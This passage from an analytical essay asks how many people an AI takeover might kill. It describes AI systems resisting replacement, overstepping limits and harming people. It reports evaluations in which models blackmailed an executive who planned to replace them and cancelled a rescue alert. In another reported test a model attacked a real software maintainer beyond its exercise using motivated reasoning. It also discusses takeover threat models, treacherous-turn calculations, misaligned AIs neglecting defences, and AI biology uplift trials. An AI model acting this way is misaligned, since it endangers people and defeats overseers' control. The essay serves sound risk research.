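Christiano also found one argument against his own view compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before our ancestors were very clever, but developers keep training AI systems as the systems become cleverer. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, enough training would remove it. A similar process might continue after a takeover, if AI systems that used no resources to help people could spread faster than those that used a few.

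Soares's claim is most convincing if an AI's concern for people has to survive the AI remaking the world in whatever way suits it best, and less convincing if the AI only has to leave alone people who plainly don't want to die. Nobody knows which case better describes how a trained system would treat its smaller preferences. The good behaviour of existing models is some evidence that training can produce concern for people, but the possibility of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop, weakens that evidence.

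#### Trade with other civilisations

The AI might also spare people because it expects to meet aliens one day, some of whom might be sad to find humanity gone and might offer something in exchange for survivors. Greenblatt thinks powerful beings who care about this sort of thing very likely exist somewhere. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism depended on trade and how much on the AI's own kindness, he guessed 60 percent and 40 percent.

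Some of this trade would be *acausal*, meaning that the two sides never communicate and each acts on its prediction of what the other would do. For example, a civilisation that has kept control of its AI could run simulations in which an AI believes it has just taken over a planet, and reward any AI that spares the inhabitants. An AI that really had taken over a planet might be unable to tell whether it was in such a simulation. If sparing people took only a billionth of its resources, it might do so just in case.

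Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends this idea and traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted on an online discussion list in 2007. The idea also appears briefly in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

Soares finds most of this implausible. The other civilisations could spend their resources on many things, and he sees no reason for them to choose us. They would also have to work out what each AI wanted in return, since one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. If humanity loses control in almost every possible history, few versions of humanity will be left with anything to offer. He accepts that an AI might plausibly store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but most people would consider this a form of death.

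Unlike kindness, trade could give an AI a reason to spare people even if its training had failed completely. But the AI would have to take a very unusual kind of argument seriously before it had killed everyone.

### Adding up the estimate

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85 percent. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that slight motives would not be enough, which gives

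0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70 percent. He also gives a 30 percent chance of a large motive, by which he means that the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. This reduces the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 percent, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. A few AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all. That leaves a chance of about 25 percent that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

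For extinction, he adds 4 percent for an active wish to kill and 5 percent for deaths in the takeover itself:

15 + 4 + 5 = 24 percent, or about 25 percent.

In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks about 35 percent of people would die on average. Expected deaths are therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

or about half.

His other guesses roughly support the 35 percent. He attributes 14 percentage points of expected deaths to expansion that stops short of extinction, which is about 16 percent of people in the cases where expansion doesn't kill everyone. He thinks the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average, or about 21 percent excluding extinction. If these risks are independent and an active wish to kill adds another 3 percent, the share who survive is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or about 64 percent, which means about 36 percent die.

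The total depends heavily on the initial 85 percent chance of slight concern. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay accepted his reasoning but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, giving 1 percent to kindness left over from training, 1 percent to acausal trade with humans in other branches of history, and most of the rest to aliens. Using 15 percent in Greenblatt's first calculation lowers the chance that slight concern protects people from 68 to 12 percent, so expansion would kill most people in the great majority of takeovers.

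These numbers are judgements, because no AI takeover has happened and there is no record of similar events from which to calculate a rate. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic "very speculative". The estimates also change a good deal. One commenter on Soares's post first put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then at nearer a third after more thought, and later at 20 percent.

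Christiano likewise warns that his own estimates might be 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11 percent. This implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people, which is close to Greenblatt's figure for expected deaths. But the agreement is weak evidence, since the two rely on many of the same arguments.

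### All or nothing

Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die, and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent do. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, his are not conditional on a takeover, so the 63 percent includes worlds in which people keep control.

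Levin mainly argues that people would fight back. If they saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would defeat the AI or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For expansion to kill billions of passive people, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost instantly. It would also have to care enough about people to take power without bloodshed, yet still be willing to kill billions of them afterwards.

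He adds that defences tend to fail all at once. An army may protect civilians from massacre for years, then lose and leave them with no protection. He compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most of these kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. He thinks an AI would likewise kill about half of humanity only if its abilities and intentions fell within a narrow range.

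Levin also doubts that a misaligned AI would calculate as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. When existing models defy people, he argues, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona. A future system might do the same and kill everyone, even if that badly damaged its own interests. If so, Greenblatt's 4 percent estimate for extinction caused by an AI that actively wants to kill people may be too low.

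Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Greenblatt's 50 percent is an average, not a prediction that about half of humanity would die in a typical takeover. He writes that the takeover itself could kill a majority of people or almost nobody. Levin's argument still counts against the part of Greenblatt's estimate in which expansion kills many people but not everyone.

Even there, the argument about resistance assumes that people still have some power to resist, but by Greenblatt's definition the AI has already taken effectively all of it. People also need not lose their power in an instant. In *AI 2027*, they hand it over gradually and willingly. The airliner comparison is weaker still, because everyone on an aeroplane hits the ground together, whereas people live in very different places and conditions. Wars and famines often kill a sizeable part of a population but far from all of it.

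Levin calculates that expected deaths, given a takeover, are about 89 percent. The figure follows if his first two groups contain all the takeovers and no other outcomes, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group:

(29 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33/37, or about 0.89.

This excludes takeovers that kill fewer than 1 percent of people. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to 33/47, or about 70 percent. If they made up 29, the figure would be 33/66, or 50 percent, the same as Greenblatt's. The gap between the two estimates may therefore depend less on how deadly a violent takeover would be than on how often an AI could take over without much violence.

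Greenblatt and Levin agree that whether a takeover would kill people should not greatly affect what people do about AI, since a takeover would be terrible either way. Christiano likewise considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. Soares has given the question little thought because he cares most about humanity losing its long-term future, which would happen even if some people survived. But a commenter on his post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If so, it would be misleading to tell them without good reason that a takeover would almost certainly kill them, just as climate campaigners shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone.

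## How much capability mass killing would take

Greenblatt and Levin both assume the argument's fifth premise, that an AI which had taken over could kill most people if it chose to. The AI might not have to be vastly cleverer than any human to do this, though writers on AI risk have often imagined it that way.

### The skills of the whole workforce

Suppose that a team of human specialists, such as microbiologists, could cause deaths on an enormous scale if they wanted to and nobody stopped them. Mass killing would then not require superhuman intelligence. An AI that can replace the entire human workforce must have the skills of every specialist in it, including microbiologists, so it could cause mass deaths even if it was no better at any job than the people who do it today.

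This would make premise 5 almost a consequence of premise 4. It is hard to imagine a system that could learn mining, power engineering and chipmaking well enough to survive alone but could not learn biology, even if it might not need biology because machines do not fall ill. The reverse does not hold, because an AI might match the specialists in one field years before it could run a power station, and during those years it would still depend on people.

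In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues for a more general version of the second step, that large numbers of roughly human-level systems could defeat people. *What if superintelligence is just weak* makes a similar point, that an AI does not have to be all-powerful to wipe people out, only better than they are. The point is a reply to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who complains that people worried about AI safety tend to assume a superintelligence could do anything.

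That reply depends on the word "better", but being cleverer does not always decide who gets hurt. Snakes have tiny brains, yet they bite about five million people a year and kill about a hundred thousand of them. What an AI could do depends on both how well it thinks and what it can reach.

The microbiologists also rely on practised hands, a laboratory and equipment to do their jobs. An AI that had read everything they had read would have none of these. Ambitious technical projects also need a team of people with different skills who catch each other's mistakes, and any member can refuse to go on, or can report the others. An AI could assemble a team from copies of itself, which might be less likely to inform on each other but more likely to share blind spots.

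These objections are strong against an AI that has only knowledge, but much weaker against a self-sufficient AI, which by definition already has machines that can do skilled physical work and already coordinates many tasks. The claim about microbiologists is therefore more plausible for the system that the six premises describe than for a chatbot that does well in a biology exam.

The argument also depends on some team of human specialists being able to kill a large part of humanity. If no team could, an AI with only their skills could not do it either, and the argument would again need an AI well beyond human ability.

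### Whether people are the nearer danger

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks many people already have the ability to cause a catastrophe. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he therefore argues that people with specialised software are a nearer danger than an AI that might one day gain that ability. Noah Smith's greatest fear about AI is also that people will misuse it.

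Sotos distinguishes an intelligence from the systems it uses to act on the world, such as weapons, machines and words. An intelligence without any such systems cannot hurt anyone, but a fairly ordinary one can do terrible harm if it controls powerful enough systems. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet state gave him the means to kill a million people in two years, which he would not have had in Switzerland.

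He uses "savant" to mean software that far exceeds people in only one or a few areas, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A superintelligence would have to excel at nearly everything, so software that excels at biology alone should arrive first. People could then use that software to do whatever a superintelligence might later do with biology.

Sotos also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose that N people could each end civilisation, and that each independently has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The median time until somebody does it is

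T = ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)).

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a probability of one in a million for each, T is 231 years. If a superintelligence is simply one more molecular biologist, it shortens this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists T is only 23 years, and the superintelligence takes off less than seven hours. (Sotos counts a collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and the numbers are illustrations.)

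This argument depends almost entirely on treating the AI as no more likely to act than a biologist. Sotos also considers a much more dangerous AI, with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and calculates that it would equal about 50,000 more biologists. He argues that so many capable people are a more immediate and more probable danger than software that wants to kill everyone. But in a world with 3,000 such biologists, adding the equivalent of 50,000 more would cut T from 231 years to about 13, making the AI by far the largest danger. The AI looks unimportant only if people are already so dangerous that it adds little to the total risk.

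There is also reason to expect the probabilities to be very different. Hardly any biologist wants to end civilisation, and one who succeeded would probably die too, along with everyone they loved. An AI that met the other five premises would have a motive and nothing to deter it, so it would be more dangerous than biologists with the same skills.

The calculation does help answer an objection to the "if" in the microbiologist argument, which is that specialists have existed for decades and no such catastrophe has happened. If all 3,000 specialists had the ability, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of one happening would be only about 0.3 percent a year. The chance of twenty years without one would be about 94 percent. We should also expect no catastrophe if none of them had the ability, so the record is very weak evidence either way.

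Sotos is more persuasive when he argues that defences are worth building even against a superintelligence. Even a brilliant plan may need physical things that do not exist yet and take time to make, and people could disrupt it in the meantime. Making dangerous technologies harder to abuse would help against both human attackers and an AI, whichever came first.

### What the test scores measure

Researchers can already check part of the microbiologist argument, namely whether AI systems have specialists' knowledge. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of practical questions about laboratory work. Human experts averaged 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. According to METR (2026), o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

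This is good evidence that AI had caught up with specialists on questions of this kind by early 2025. It is much weaker evidence that o3 could do a specialist's job, and o3 still missed more than half the marks. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a score on it as a measure of relevant knowledge, which falls well short of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

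Even comparing scores takes some care. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tests only the 107 text-only questions out of 279, leaving out the 172 that require images. Experts answer only the questions in their own fields, so human and machine averages come from different sets of questions.

Exam questions also come with the relevant facts already picked out, unlike laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks partly for this reason. In the lab, experiments fail, images are ambiguous and observations conflict, but many existing tests use charts and pictures selected for published papers.

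Another test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), measures how well AI agents decide what a laboratory should do next. It took 20 real decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. It gave the agents the information available at the time, hid what the laboratory decided, and marked their choices against 20 to 22 criteria based on that decision. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

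The scores are imprecise because there were only 20 tasks, with one attempt at each. (The 95 percent range for GPT-6 Astra is 34 to 48 percent.) A different decision might sometimes have been just as sensible as the laboratory's. But the result fits a wider pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, in Scientific American, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

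### Trials with novices

A more direct way to find out what AI adds is to give it to people with little training and see what they can do. The results differ greatly between work at a computer and work in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted with only the internet.

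*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory of how much AI helps novices with biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biological tasks. A random half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The other half could use the internet but not AI. The main outcome was how many people in each group completed a core sequence of tasks.

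Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

There were some signs that AI helped with parts of the work. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps, though none of the differences in success rates was statistically significant across all participants. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

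Over the weeks, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. But as *BioTIER* (2026) points out, too few people in either group finished for the trial to rule out a smaller effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed the sequence, about twice the rate of the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

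Smaller studies show much the same contrast. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials of whether AI helps people with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, found no significant benefit. Of two laboratory studies in 2025, one with eight participants found no evidence of a benefit. The other, with ten, found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to be conclusive. A further trial reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The later models appear to help more, at least on some tasks, and the 2025 laboratory results don't show how much models released since then would help.

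All of these trials were designed to study misuse, so they measure how much an AI helps a person. They don't directly measure what a misaligned AI could do on its own account with whatever people and machines it controlled. In Zhang's results, models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, because the novices did not get the best out of them. This suggests that a trial of novices can underestimate a model's knowledge.

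But the models in Zhang's study only had to produce answers. In the laboratory, people had to turn knowledge into physical work, and about 19 out of 20 people with AI failed to finish. An AI without capable robots would face the same problem. The trials therefore count against the idea that an AI with expert knowledge could already do what experts do. They leave open what a self-sufficient AI could do, since it could do the physical work itself.

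### From mass death to extinction

Killing a large part of humanity and killing all of it are very different tasks. There are about eight billion people. An event that killed 90 percent of them would leave 800 million alive, and one that killed 99.99 percent would still leave 800,000.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, led a 2025 study of whether AI could close that gap. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

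They considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and might rebuild. They also did not think ordinary climate change would kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up. But they could not rule out extinction in every scenario they examined, and they regarded a pandemic as a plausible threat. Overall, they found that extinction would be "immensely challenging" to bring about, though not impossible, and could not happen by accident.

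Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, an event would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of people. Killing that many would require someone to continue after society had begun to collapse, so extinction is probably better understood as a long campaign than as a single disaster.

From their scenarios, the team identified four things that an AI would need:

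1. It would have to adopt the aim of causing extinction.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They also thought somebody might plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

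Even an AI that meets all six premises might not satisfy the first requirement. If it kills only to remove resistance, it has no reason to pursue survivors who cannot threaten it. On RAND's reasoning, its attempt would therefore fall short of extinction unless it also wanted something that required everyone to die.

None of this is very reassuring about mass death. Vermeer says his team was not interested in global catastrophe or the collapse of society, because it wanted to take extinction seriously. An AI might therefore fall short of RAND's requirements for extinction and still kill billions. It would not have to meet the fourth requirement if it spared the people it needed.

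#### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on risks of this kind, replied that RAND had focused on the means of killing when the loss of control matters more. People who seize power usually show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, and rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had that sort of control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

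The Observatory also objects that RAND examined only three kinds of threat, while a system much cleverer than the researchers might find others. This is possible, but nobody can assess a threat that nobody has thought of. The objection is a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion, but it gives little reason to believe the opposite.

The point about control is stronger. Even if extinction is very hard to cause, takeover may not be, so RAND's findings are little evidence about whether people could lose control of AI. An AI that already controlled the world's governments and industry would also find RAND's second and third requirements much easier to meet.

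But the example of Rotterdam also weakens the argument that an AI would kill most people to end their resistance. If one death in 8,000 is enough to make people give up, an AI has no need to kill the rest. The Dutch could expect most of the population to survive the occupation, whereas people who expected to die anyway would have much less reason to stop fighting. An AI that wanted an easy victory would therefore have a reason to make surrender look safe.

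### Whether defences would improve too

An AI with the skills of every human specialist would presumably not be the only such AI. If systems like it were doing all the world's work, that would include medical research, computer security and public health. In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, used this idea to object to the ending of *AI 2027*.

Buterin accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument, including the arrival of superintelligence. He objects to its assumption that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install protective equipment in people's buildings.

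He expects defences against disease to work best in combination. He roughly estimates that measures that cut the spread of an infection by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5 would together cut it by a factor of 18, though none of them would be enough alone. He also thinks that computer security will eventually favour defenders, because developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. People could use their own AI to analyse what an extremely persuasive AI told them.

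Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with these defences. But the defences would not have to be perfect to be useful. An AI that already has a powerful position would risk losing it by attacking, so a good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

The earlier model of the treacherous turn, in which an AI attacks only if its chance of success is above 1 − p, shows when deterrence would work. Suppose that p, the chance that people override the AI anyway, is 10 percent, and that better defences reduce its chance of success from 95 to 80 percent. The attack would probably still succeed, but the AI would not attempt it, because it needs a chance above 90 percent. If p is 80 percent, the same defences would not deter the AI, because it needs only a chance above 20 percent. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that people trust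 and are unlikely to override, such as the one in *AI 2027*.

Buterin states three conditions for his defences to succeed on a large scale. The AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, or control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

#### The reply from *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments and agreed with much of it. He accepts that a friendly AI working with a rival company could quickly prepare countermeasures to any particular method of attack. He also suspects that real events would be messier than the AI 2027 scenario, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly to save words.

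Kokotajlo's main reply is that by then there might be no friendly rival. He expects the leading company to buy, join or defeat its competitors. If every leading AI is misaligned, people would be relying on the same AIs that threaten them to build their defences. Those AIs could fund many impressive projects and quietly neglect any that would work. Even a friendly AI might be too late if it was six months behind. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

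Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, thinks it matters more whether people can learn to tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one. Misaligned AIs would have to stop people from discovering how. He thinks a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain systems only somewhat more capable than people.

Another participant, Tom Davidson, doubts that a six-month lead would be decisive, since building things in the physical world takes years for everyone. He also thinks people could catch an AI neglecting their defences. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare them with a list from human experts. If the AI had missed an excellent idea that the experts had, that would be suspicious. Davidson doubts, though, that a company would make the effort. Kokotajlo answers that people outside OpenAI could already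 list reforms the company ought to make, find few of them under way, and still not agree that anything sinister was going on.

They also disagree about what several misaligned AIs would do. Lukas Finnveden argues that they would probably cooperate to overthrow people and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why one of the AIs would not instead make a deal with people and inform on the others. People can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible, while AIs plotting an illegal takeover would have to trust one another without that backing. Finnveden agrees that such deals are worth offering, but doubts that people would offer enough.

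So both sides think defences could work if somebody trustworthy built them in time. Buterin's objection is strong in a world with several independent AI developers, at least one of which has an AI that people can rely on. It is weak in the world of *AI 2027*, where a few cooperating systems control nearly everything, but the scenario assumes that world. If Buterin is right, racing to build a single dominant AI is itself dangerous, because it removes the rivals who could help if that AI turned out to be misaligned.

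Defenders also benefit from more time, as Kokotajlo agrees, but only if they use it. Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI always keeps ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. An AI with the skills of every specialist could help build those defences, but somebody would have to ask it to, and then pay to put them in place before they were needed.

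## What tests of AI models show about harmful means to an end

The argument begins with the claim that an AI will harm people if the harm serves its goal. Researchers can test this on existing models by giving a model a goal, putting a person in its way and seeing what it does. In such tests, models have sometimes chosen to cause serious harm, but it is much harder to determine why.

### A person in the way

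The test closest to the argument comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Nobody suggested using the affair against him. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

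In another version, the executive was close to death in a locked server room, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. This is killing as a means, like the farmer's poisoning of the voles, because the executive would have gone ahead with the replacement if he had survived despite the cancelled alert.

Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the firm's plans was enough to make some models cause harm. When neither was present, harmful behaviour almost disappeared. Instructions not to endanger people reduced harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

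Lynch and colleagues call the lethal scenario extremely contrived. They left the models few harmless ways to succeed, and they put the important facts so close together that a model might have used the affair because details in a story usually matter to the plot. They also knew of no model that had behaved like this in real use.

Newer models seem to pass the published versions of the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a companion scenario about corporate espionage to test whether a different way of prompting would reduce harm. The models took no harmful actions in any of the 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompting method, although a length limit cut off some answers before the model had finished refusing. Developers may have trained the behaviour out of their models. But a model that has learned about a well-known test can pass it without having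 changed in any other way, and *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public scenarios.

### Nuclear decisions

The evidence on mass killing comes from simulated crises. *Nuclear Deployed!* (2025) describes 14,400 simulations in which 12 models acted as autonomous agents. Being helpful conflicted with being harmless and honest, but nobody deliberately pushed the models towards harm. Some agents still took catastrophic actions and used deception, and some disobeyed instructions or orders from a superior. Better reasoning often increased the risk, so there is little reason to expect cleverer models to avoid the problem automatically. *Nuclear Deployed!* concludes that it has proved that catastrophic risks exist in autonomous agents. That seems too strong, because a simulation can show that a model will choose a catastrophic option in a test, but not how often it would do so with real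 weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly.

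In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and never won, but when there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time. This fits the earlier model of the treacherous turn, in which an AI that expects to lose anyway has little reason to hold back. However, Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the difference.

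Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

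Payne's figures are per game and the other study's are per decision, which explains part of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If each decision were independent, a model that used nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent of its decisions would use them at least once in about 26 percent of games of that length, which is still far below Payne's figures. The rest of the gap may come from playing a long game against an opponent who is also escalating, rather than answering a single question.

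#### Playing a part

Both studies also give some reason to think the models were playing a role. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and models playing that leader then wrote about exploiting their reputation for unpredictability. Seven of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. One would expect this if the models were partly imitating how they thought each country would behave. But Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be strategically appropriate, and their study cannot show whether it was.

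The same objection applies to the blackmail scenario, since many novels and films feature machines that turn on people who want to switch them off. A model that has learned from such stories may continue one when it is placed in a similar situation.

Role-play can still be dangerous. An AI that controlled real equipment while acting out a story about a ruthless leader could kill people. But if role-play is the explanation, the danger depends on which story a situation resembles. An AI playing a careful assistant would not necessarily have a hidden reason to harm anyone, whereas an AI that wanted people out of its way would have one whatever its role.

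### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

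In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 was using the project to reach the data. The maintainer was not trying to stop it, and it had no reason to get the maintainer out of the way. The incident is therefore evidence on whether a model will harm a bystander to finish a job, but it is not an example of an AI removing resistance.

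#### Whether it was an honest mistake

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the exercise, so it might simply have been confused. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recreating the situation just before the attack. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could not affect anyone.

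Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. It seems to have recognized both facts but given them little weight when it acted.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They are concerned that it continued at all. But the fall from 25 runs to 3 suggests that Mythos 5's behavior depended a good deal on what its task allowed and very little on what would happen to the maintainer.

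Models other than Mythos 5 also did this. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

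Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another, which was circular, was that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a real stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons across the models, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was fake.

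Ordinary confusion should produce some mistakes in the other direction too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that would let it finish the task influenced how it read the evidence. They suspect that training favours models that reason this way, but they did not know enough about the training to test this.

Inattention, rather than a calculated decision to hurt someone, probably explains some of the attacks, though the harm to the maintainer would be the same. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A direct question prompts a model to reason about that harm, which it might not have done while it worked.

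#### Other models and other exercises

Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether such attacks were common. A run counted as an attempted attack if the model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted attacks | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
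| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

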